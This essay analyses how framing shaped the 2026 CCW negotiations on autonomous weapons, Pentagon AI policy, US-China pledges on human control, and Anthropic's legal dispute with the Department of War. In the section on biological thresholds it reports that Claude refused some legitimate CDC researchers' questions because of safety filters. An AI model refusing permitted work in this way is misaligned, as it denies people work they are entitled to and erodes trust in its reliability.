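The blinding laser ban is the only complete weapons ban that states have negotiated within the CCW, and they agreed to it before armies had widely introduced the lasers. The ICRC did most of the persuading quietly. Between 1989 and 1991 it held four expert meetings at which doctors, lawyers and engineers discussed how such lasers damage the eye and how blindness affects a person. The campaign against mines was much more public, combining data from field hospitals with photographs of survivors, and it grew to more than a thousand organizations. According to research that Rosert and Sauer cite, its campaigners presented civilians as the most likely victims despite data to the contrary.

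The campaign against killer robots borrowed its central charge, that the weapon can't distinguish soldiers from civilians, from the campaigns against mines and cluster munitions. That charge will always be true of mines, but better software could make it false for autonomous weapons. Campaigners also treated autonomous weapons as a category, like mines. But autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon and operators can switch on or off, so it is hard to say which weapons are the bad ones. In 2020 there were also no photographs of victims. There are now some from Zaporizhzhia, but a drone that chooses its own target causes the same wounds as a piloted one, so no injury will come to symbolize autonomous weapons the way a missing leg symbolizes mines.

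They therefore recommended three changes:

- Stress human dignity instead of civilian casualties, since better technology can't answer that argument.
- Ask governments to keep human control over weapons instead of asking them to ban a category.
- Press the CCW to decide by majority vote, which they say the convention allows, instead of leaving it.

The second recommendation has held up best because it avoids the problem of definition. They also expected the public to react more strongly to the argument from dignity, but the later drone experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka gives little support to that. Figures about the risk to civilians changed many more answers than the principle of dignity did. Diplomats may react differently from survey respondents, however, because they may find a disputed forecast about accuracy easier to dismiss than a principle.

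Majority voting would have achieved less than it seems, because a CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it. Russia could have lost a vote and then ignored the result, much as it could ignore a treaty made elsewhere, although the issue would have stayed in the CCW.

### Which words survived

The phrase "meaningful human control" came from Article 36, a British organization in the campaign. SIPRI records that diplomats spent much of 2025 discussing a later version, "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Replacing "meaningful" with "context-appropriate" helps governments that want room for their own interpretation, because each can decide what its context requires. The new version still included "human control", however, and in March 2026 the American delegation opposed that term and reportedly offered "good faith human judgment and care" instead. Its opposition suggests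 that the American government did not consider the term empty.

The expert group's final report in September kept them. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that the report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. It also lists what disappeared after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes:

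- the reference to ethical considerations
- the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability
- the references to the design and development of weapons
- all international law except the laws of war

These cuts weaken the dignity framing most, because the reference to ethics was the obvious place for it. Leaving out human rights law also removes part of the framing's legal basis, since Asaro and Heyns relied on that law's rule against arbitrary killing. The cuts also removed the terms the ICRC uses to describe unpredictable weapons. The remaining phrase also suits commanders, who want their weapons to work as intended.

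The phrase "human control" had spread beyond the CCW by then. In late 2025 the General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links the resolution to Guterres's warnings to the Security Council. Britain, France and the United States had already promised that people would keep control of their nuclear weapons, but they voted against the resolution, so agreeing with the phrase evidently did not mean they would let the UN hold them to it.

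### From the first talks to the October vote

For years the talks led mostly to agreements to keep talking. After three informal meetings, governments set up the expert group in 2016. In November 2018 they agreed to continue the following year, with less time and no clear objective, according to a campaign press release that the Future of Life Institute republished as *Handful of Countries* (2018). The campaign blamed a few states, above all Russia and the United States. The review conference of December 2021, which supporters had called a historic opportunity, also failed to agree on a ban. In *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots*, Kahn (2021) also named Britain, India and Israel among the opponents. In 2023 governments told the expert group to develop elements of an instrument, without specifying what kind.

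That year Guterres and Spoljaric also set a deadline of 2026, but accounts differ on what was due by then. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, describes it as Guterres's deadline for launching negotiations. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said Guterres wanted a binding instrument negotiated and concluded by the end of 2026, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). Her version is more reliable, because she works for him and because it matches Fox News' *UN revisits 'killer robot' regulations as concerns about AI-controlled weapons grow*, which reported in May 2025 on his deadline for a legally binding solution. The November conference could hardly have met that deadline even if it had succeeded, since it only had to decide whether negotiations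 should begin.

The deadline may still have helped by giving supporters a date to organize around. In 2020, 30 members of the CCW supported a ban. According to Human Rights Watch, by September 2026, 76 states wanted to start negotiating binding rules, and 70 of them were CCW members. Those 70 are about 55% of the CCW's 128 members, enough for a simple majority but 16 short of two thirds.

On October 29, 163 states in the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted for a resolution calling for negotiations. All UN members sit on the committee, so the total can exceed the CCW's membership. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. Nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. Britain and India, which Kahn had listed among the opponents in 2021, did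 not vote against the resolution.

A similar number of states, more than 160, had backed a 2023 resolution that only asked the world to address the risks. Keeping that support for a much stronger request was an achievement for the campaign. The United States had voted for the milder text in 2023, but it moved to open opposition after both the wording and the president had changed. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian research institute CIGI, connects the American position with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's motto, "Maximum lethality, not tepid legality".

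China is the hardest of the large powers to classify. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told Excélsior that China is deliberately ambiguous and says it favors a binding instrument "when conditions have matured". A government can hold that position indefinitely without voting no. SIPRI reports that in the expert group, China joined Israel, Russia and the United States in insisting that the talks cover only "lethal" weapons.

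### The review conference of November 2026

Governments came to Geneva with three proposed timetables. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a compromise with a draft by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States wanted five years to discuss non-binding guidelines. Excélsior dates this plan to early October, while NPR's *U.N. talks fall short of hopes for legally binding rules* (2026) says the United States proposed it during the conference. It may have been proposed twice.

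In the preceding week, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement by Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, warned of "existential dangers" and "devastating consequences for humanity". The harms it listed were unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks, biased algorithms and a loss of accountability, none of which threatens humanity's survival. Guterres called the weapons "merciless" in his message to the conference, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons* (2026).

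Some of the evidence people cited for urgency was also about weapons that were not autonomous. NPR reported that drones had caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026, by the UN's count, but that people still controlled them. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not have covered those drones.

Russia objected to the agenda on the first day of the conference. The dispute was about whether the European Union, an observer, could speak, according to Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). Excélsior reports that Russia wanted to stop the EU from denouncing the war in Ukraine. The dispute was not about autonomous weapons, but it used up time that treaty supporters needed.

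The most detailed account of what followed is by Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and the decisive meetings were closed. In his account the text changed as follows:

| When | What the conference would agree to do |
|---|---|
| Schialer's draft, October 23 | Negotiate a draft protocol by 2028 |
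| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | "Negotiate" an "instrument", including "prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an "instrument", with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

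Russia's chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had given him no instructions to accept any negotiations. Other delegates suspected a familiar tactic, in which a diplomat gains concessions by saying that his government can't compromise. If it was a tactic, it worked, because supporters kept dropping wording in the hope of an agreement.

The Associated Press and NPR both confirm that the text was weakened and that Russia and the United States were among the states resisting binding rules. The claim that Russia in particular refused the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" rests mainly on Løvold, who describes the second refusal only as reported. His headline blames both powers, but in his account of the last night only Russia refuses particular words. This doesn't show that the United States would have accepted them, since it had no need to object when Russia was already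 doing so.

Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the final mandate gives an expert group two years to "elaborate" (in some reports, "develop") an instrument by consensus and recommend what legal form it should take, possibly a binding protocol. Nakamitsu called the outcome a significant achievement and said that the path to a binding instrument was still open. One campaigner told NPR that it was a "nothing burger", and the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

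The verb may matter less than the people who fought over it believed, and losing the word "protocol" was probably the bigger concession. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored a General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding treaty five years later. But that committee's mandate specified a convention, while the autonomous weapons mandate specifies only an instrument. That could be a treaty or a non-binding document, and any member can object when the time comes to choose.

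### Framing or the veto

One explanation is that campaigners' framing put autonomous weapons on the agenda and persuaded most of the world's governments to support a treaty. Another is that a few governments wanted the weapons, the consensus rule gave them a veto, and different framing would not have changed the outcome. Both can be true, because framing could have built support for a treaty without being able to overcome the veto.

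The consensus rule can't be the whole reason for the result, because the CCW banned blinding lasers under the same rule. The United States changed its mind about those, but the ban it accepted was narrow. It covers only lasers designed to blind people permanently, so armies gave up very little and kept the lasers they use to measure distance or destroy sensors. Autonomous weapons offer them much more. Alexander Kmentt, an Austrian diplomat who has long worked for a treaty and so has no reason to exaggerate the weapons' appeal, says in *Geopolitics and the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) that armed forces want them for their speed, their efficiency and the soldiers' lives they could save. The consensus rule gives states a veto, and here two of the strongest military powers wanted to use it.

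Campaigners were already complaining about Russian obstruction in 2018, before jamming in the Ukraine war drove both armies toward autonomy. The war has made autonomy more valuable to Russia and may have hardened its position, but it didn't create that position.

By November 2026 governments had also heard every framing that calls for limits. Georgia Hinds of the ICRC told NPR that letting an algorithm decide who dies was a moral red line. In the same report, Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute warned that criminals and armed groups could easily buy or build such weapons, which is close to the self-interest argument Russell made in Geneva in 2015. Other campaigners spoke of existential dangers. Russia still objected to negotiating. It seems unlikely that the campaign failed for lack of a better argument, though nobody can test the arguments it never made.

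Military interest can also explain much of the majority vote. Most of the 163 states are unlikely to lead in autonomous weapons, so a rule that restrains stronger neighbors suits them whatever they think about human dignity. Voting in a General Assembly committee also commits a state to almost nothing. The vote is therefore weaker evidence that states were persuaded than its size suggests.

National interest explains less about what the majority asked for. Weaker states that only wanted to restrain stronger ones could have proposed limits on range, numbers or exports, as older arms treaties do. They asked for human control, an idea that campaigners had developed and that had no settled place in the laws of war in 2013. Fifty countries, including France, a major arms producer, said on October 22 that it was urgent to establish human control over the use of force. The framing most clearly affected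 what the majority demanded. There is much less evidence that it changed the mind of any government with a strong military reason to refuse.

Russia could have blocked any mandate but accepted a two-year one, perhaps because it would otherwise have looked isolated. But a weak mandate also keeps the subject in a forum where Russia has a veto, and gives hesitant governments a reason not to start talks elsewhere. A government that cared only about its weapons might well have chosen the same result, so the mandate doesn't show that Russia gave way to pressure.

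Supporters could now take the issue out of the CCW, as the opponents of mines did. In 2020 Rosert and Sauer advised against this, partly because too few states were ready. They cited a rule of thumb that a new norm starts to spread by itself once about a third of all states, including influential ones, support it. Seventy-six states are more than a third, and three times the 25 that had backed a declaration on cluster munitions before Norway took that issue out of the CCW and got a treaty. The countries most likely to use autonomous weapons would probably not join a treaty made this way. The mine ban has influenced even some states that never joined it, but in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all neighbors of Russia, decided to leave it because they thought they might need mines.

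## How framing shaped the policies of governments and AI companies

In Geneva any one of 128 states could block a decision, but a defense secretary or the head of a company can change policy in a day, so a framing can affect their policies more easily. Its influence is still hard to prove, because leaders also choose words to defend what they had already decided to do. Comparing them with other people who named the same danger can help. If some of those people chose a different policy, the framing can't be the whole explanation.

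### A race in which "speed wins"

The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon has called itself since September 2025, set out its AI strategy in a memorandum that Hegseth signed on January 9. He described military AI as a race and named losing the American lead as the danger. He wrote that "speed wins" and told his staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which in AI research means how well a system's behavior matches what people want from it.

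Most of his orders fit that danger closely:

- The armed forces should get the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement that isn't in a statute.
- Officials must remove "blockers" in testing, certification and contracting, and weigh risks as if the country were at war.
- Within 180 days, every contract for AI services must allow "any lawful use".

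He also started seven projects, including Swarm Forge, which tests new ways of fighting with AI, and Agent Network, which covers everything from planning a campaign to carrying out an attack. A simulation project is called Ender's Foundry, apparently after *Ender's Game*, a novel in which a boy destroys a real civilization while believing he is in a simulation.

The Navy Department later made the same trade-off between speed and alignment in its own strategy, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. The Navy plans to run language models and AI agents on warships, where they would have to keep working when an enemy jams communications. Imperfect alignment matters more there than in an office because nobody ashore could step in. Hegseth's memorandum ordered the department's existing AI guidance to match it, so the Navy's strategy isn't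 independent support for his view.

Even if Hegseth ranked the two risks correctly, officials can't tell from his ranking how much testing to do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that adopting a system a year late would do 100 units of harm and that an unreliable system would do 50. A two-week test would add only about 4 units of harm from delay, and if it removed half the harm from unreliability, it would prevent 25. Officials need to compare the harm each test would prevent with the harm from the delay it would cause. Hegseth told them to measure how fast they deploy systems, which gives them a reason to notice only the delay.

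### Whether it is an arms race

Scharre has long disliked the phrase "AI arms race". In a 2021 article for the *Texas National Security Review*, he argued that the term properly describes rivals who build up their forces unusually fast in response to each other, and that military spending on AI was too small a share of defense budgets to qualify. He also regards AI as a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than battleships. He worried that each side, afraid of the other fielding AI first, would cut its testing short, leaving both with unsafe systems.

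His point about budgets is five years old, and spending has grown since then, but the one about technology has held up better. Hegseth's own plan relies on hundreds of billions of dollars of private investment in AI, and companies are spending most of that money to sell products to civilians.

Kritski and Almeida add that AI is not a race with a finish line, and that describing it as one may raise tensions and increase the risks both sides want to avoid. For example, a Chinese planner who reads that the Pentagon will accept imperfect alignment for the sake of speed may see another reason to hurry. But the planner already had reasons to hurry, and nobody has shown that the Pentagon's wording added to them. Rivalry between the two countries could explain both the arming and the way people talk about it.

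The usual reply is that rivals really are arming. The Decoder describes Georgetown University research on thousands of purchasing requests from the Chinese armed forces, which show that China is testing AI for uncrewed combat vehicles, ship tracking and finding targets on land, at sea and in space. The requests show what the military wants, not how well the technology works, but together with the drone war in Ukraine they leave little doubt that a military competition exists. Scharre doesn't deny this. He worries that competitors will skip testing, and although a rival's drones are a good reason to build drones, they don't justify leaving them untested.

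The arms-race framing seems to have caused some of Hegseth's policy. A 30-day deadline for new models makes little sense unless one believes in the race. But the framing alone can't explain his attitude to safety, because the previous administration also feared losing its lead. In October 2024 President Biden told the security agencies to adopt AI faster, but the accompanying rules banned some uses and required testing of risky systems. Officials also had reasons for haste that didn't involve a rival. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, note that Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, thinks the department has long used too little AI.

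The AI race looks more like a justification for the "any lawful use" clause than the reason for it. Hegseth put the clause under a heading about replacing "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism", next to a complaint about diversity programs. The clause settles whether the government or a supplier sets the limits on military AI, so he would probably have wanted it even if the United States had no rival.

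### Promises of human control

In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's written account. The statement addressed the danger of losing human control, but it required no known change to either country's forces. Since 2022, American policy had already been to keep a person in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's nuclear decision, which is a broader commitment than the joint statement. The statement was a bigger step for China, which had not joined a similar promise that Britain, France and the United States made in 2022.

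The framing seems to have described what both governments already wanted. Their promise not to automate launch decisions still has some value, because a later leader who wanted to automate one would have to break the promise in public. But the promise doesn't cover AI that sorts warning data, where the danger is greater.

Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026. In September their governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the business channel CNBC that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*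 quotes two versions of the agreement from that interview, and they differ a good deal. (Bessent called AI "SI", for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term.)

| Statement | What people must control | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| American nuclear policy, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and carrying out a nuclear decision | Which actions are critical |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Warning data and advice |
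| Bessent's first version, 2026 | "Any military decisions" that AI makes | What counts as involvement |
| Bessent's second version, 2026 | The launch of a "major military operation" | Every decision after the launch |
| Chinese state media on Xi's remarks, 2026 | AI in general | Whether weapons are included |

Under the first version, an autonomous weapon might be forbidden. Under the second, a drone that picks its own human targets would not break the promise as long as a person had started the operation. Vladimir Putin ordered the invasion of Ukraine himself, so the second version would permit every drone in that war.

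VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the Chinese news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi said the two countries should keep AI under human control. That is compatible with Bessent's account but doesn't confirm it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. Without a text, each government can describe the agreement as it prefers, and officers in either army have no rule to apply.

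Bessent used the arms-race framing in the same interview. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him as saying that the United States "must stay ahead" and that human involvement had "nothing to do with competition". Trump announced "joint guardrails" with China and added that "whoever wins SI wins". Three days before the summit, his Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips. In September Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. The promise of human control evidently didn't replace the race, and it may have been possible only because it required neither side to slow down.

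Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. He also said too few concrete scenarios show how AI errors could start or widen a war. Altmann and Sauer's scenario of opposing swarms is one, but officials would need others based on their own forces before they could write useful limits.

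The September channel is a more practical result than the November promise. If an American drone fires on a Chinese patrol by mistake, a working line of communication could help both sides keep the incident from escalating. The lost-control framing also seems more likely to have caused the channel than any other part of these talks, because governments have little reason to set up a channel for AI incidents unless they fear them. The November agreement has not yet produced a policy.

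### Why Anthropic refused

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms were looser for military customers than for the public, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. The company gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

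In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), the company's chief executive gave different reasons for the two refusals. He objected to mass domestic surveillance on moral and political grounds, calling it "incompatible with democratic values" even where it is legal. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because he considered today's most advanced models "simply not reliable enough" and thought they would endanger American troops and civilians. He added that such weapons may one day prove critical to national defense, and that he had offered to help the Pentagon make the models more reliable.

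This is far from the dignity framing, under which Heyns would object even to a perfectly accurate machine. Amodei's main objection would disappear once the machines were accurate enough. He came somewhat closer to Heyns when he wrote that, without proper oversight, autonomous weapons can't be relied on to exercise the critical judgment of trained troops, but better oversight would meet that objection too. The February statement opens with the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies against their rivals, so the company used the arms-race framing for its own side. Amodei didn't argue from catastrophe in the statement, although an essay he published in January had warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism", which resembles the older fear of weapons that never refuse a ruler's orders.

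The reliability argument was probably the easiest for a military customer to accept, and Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" when he met Amodei on February 24. Its weakness is that the customer can answer that it will judge reliability for itself. Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department.

### Why the Pentagon retaliated

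At that meeting Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers through whom an enemy might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

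Their public reason was authority over the military. Trump wrote that a company would not dictate how the military fights, and Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over operations. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later repeated that control of the military belongs to the president and the department, not a technology company. This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic, and a commander has good reason not to depend on a supplier's conscience in the middle of a battle.

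The formal reason, which Michael gave in a four-page memorandum of March 2, was technical: Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a war. He also complained that the company had demanded an approval role in operations, had become hostile through the press, and had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. He later explained that by an approval role he meant what Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting, that the Pentagon would have to call them for an exception to one of the two limits. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, denied ever wanting a part in operational decisions. Michael's complaint had some basis, since a general who must call a supplier before using a weapon does not fully control it, but the call would have been required only for the two forbidden uses.

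The fear of sabotage has much less support. The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts and cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a draft contract. Trump and Hegseth had announced the punishment three days before the date on Michael's memorandum. "Supply chain risk" therefore looks like a justification that officials worked out after deciding to punish Anthropic.

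Anthropic's argument about reliability looks more like a cause of its policy, because the limits were in its terms before the dispute and keeping them was expensive. The company told the courts that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. It may also have gained a reputation for principle among customers and employees, so its motives may not have been entirely selfless.

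### Two courts on the same question

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two laws to punish it. The judges had to decide whether Anthropic's public warnings had caused the punishment.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | August 27, mostly for Anthropic | September 25, for the Pentagon, by 2 to 1 |
| What makes a supplier a risk | An adversary might sabotage the system, which requires a bad motive | The product might fail the military, whatever the supplier's motive |
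| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticizing it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

Both rulings on the designation can stand because the two laws define a risk differently, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Huamani's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes the appeals judges as having "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions. They held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought this law required a hostile motive too.

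The courts disagree about why Anthropic was punished. The appeals judges attributed the punishment to the company's refusal because of the timing, in a passage that Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces. Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon still gave it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Amodei's January essay brought no punishment either. Hegseth acted only after the company's final refusal. According to Reason (2026), the same court had also named the refusal as the impetus in an April order.

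The California judge gave more weight to the officials' words and to how far their actions went. Michael's memorandum listed the company's behavior in the press among his reasons, and Hegseth's post attacked its "sanctimonious rhetoric". A refused contract term explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but not why Hegseth also told military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military. The most likely explanation, which draws on both rulings, is that the refusal ended the contract and anger at the criticism made the punishment harsher.

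On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on November 18, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later the request was still pending. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expected the court to grant it because the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it, but the appeals ruling doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government.

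Anthropic's warnings about catastrophe have also been used against it. Foretek (2026) reports in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that a think tank allied with Trump filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, which cites the company's statements about the threats advanced AI poses to the world. People who call their product dangerous may hope for careful rules, but they also give a government a reason to take control of that product.

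The dispute has had little visible effect on weapons. According to The Decoder, OpenAI soon made its own Pentagon agreement with similar limits that depend on contractual and technical safeguards. In June Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human judgment and accountability as the armed forces adopt AI, but Congress has passed neither.

### Biological thresholds and ordinary weapons

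AI companies name a different danger in their safety policies, which set thresholds for what a model can do before it needs stronger safeguards. Under its April 2025 policy, OpenAI put a model in its "High" category if the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. The policy was meant to prevent severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's threshold at the time was similar but also covered nuclear and radiological weapons.

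This version of the mass-killing framing seems to have changed company policy, since both companies added safeguards in 2025 without waiting for proof that they were needed. The filters that stop would-be poisoners also stop some legitimate scientists. That year the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, an American health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused to answer some of its researchers' questions, presumably because of such filters. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The Pentagon later used the episode in court to help justify punishing Anthropic for its limits on another kind of weapon. It argued that the refusals were evidence that Claude might refuse orders in wartime, and the appeals judges accepted this as part of a reasonable case.

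The thresholds don't cover conventional weapons. A model could help an army find a thousand targets a day without crossing any of them. The strike on the school in Minab killed far fewer people than OpenAI's example of severe harm. The thresholds also concern what a stranger might do with a model, while an army is a customer whose use of the model depends on a contract.

Companies have generally dealt with conventional weapons in their terms of use or statements of principle, which they can rewrite quickly. OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, though it kept a ban on developing weapons. On February 4, 2025, Google dropped its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons. The same day, its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, published a new version of its safety thresholds, which cover help with biological weapons.

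That coincidence is weak evidence that attention to biology crowds out attention to ordinary weapons, because Google's executives gave a different reason. They cited a global competition for leadership in AI and said that democracies should lead it. The arms-race framing may have been sincere, but it was also convenient, since rival companies were already selling AI to armed forces. Anthropic is a counterexample to crowding out, because it had detailed rules on biological weapons and still refused to allow fully autonomous weapons.

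Money probably explains the pattern better than limited attention does. No lawful customer wants to start a pandemic, so a company loses little revenue by forbidding help with one, while armies pay well for targeting software. Nobody seems to have published evidence that companies moved staff or testing from conventional weapons to biology, which would be needed to show crowding out.

Companies could still treat autonomous and biological weapons more alike. Amodei's case against autonomous weapons depends on how often Claude makes mistakes, but his statement gave no error rate. Anthropic publishes the results of testing its models on biological weapons. If it and its competitors also published how often their models mistake civilians for soldiers in simulated attacks, generals and critics could use the same error rates in their arguments.
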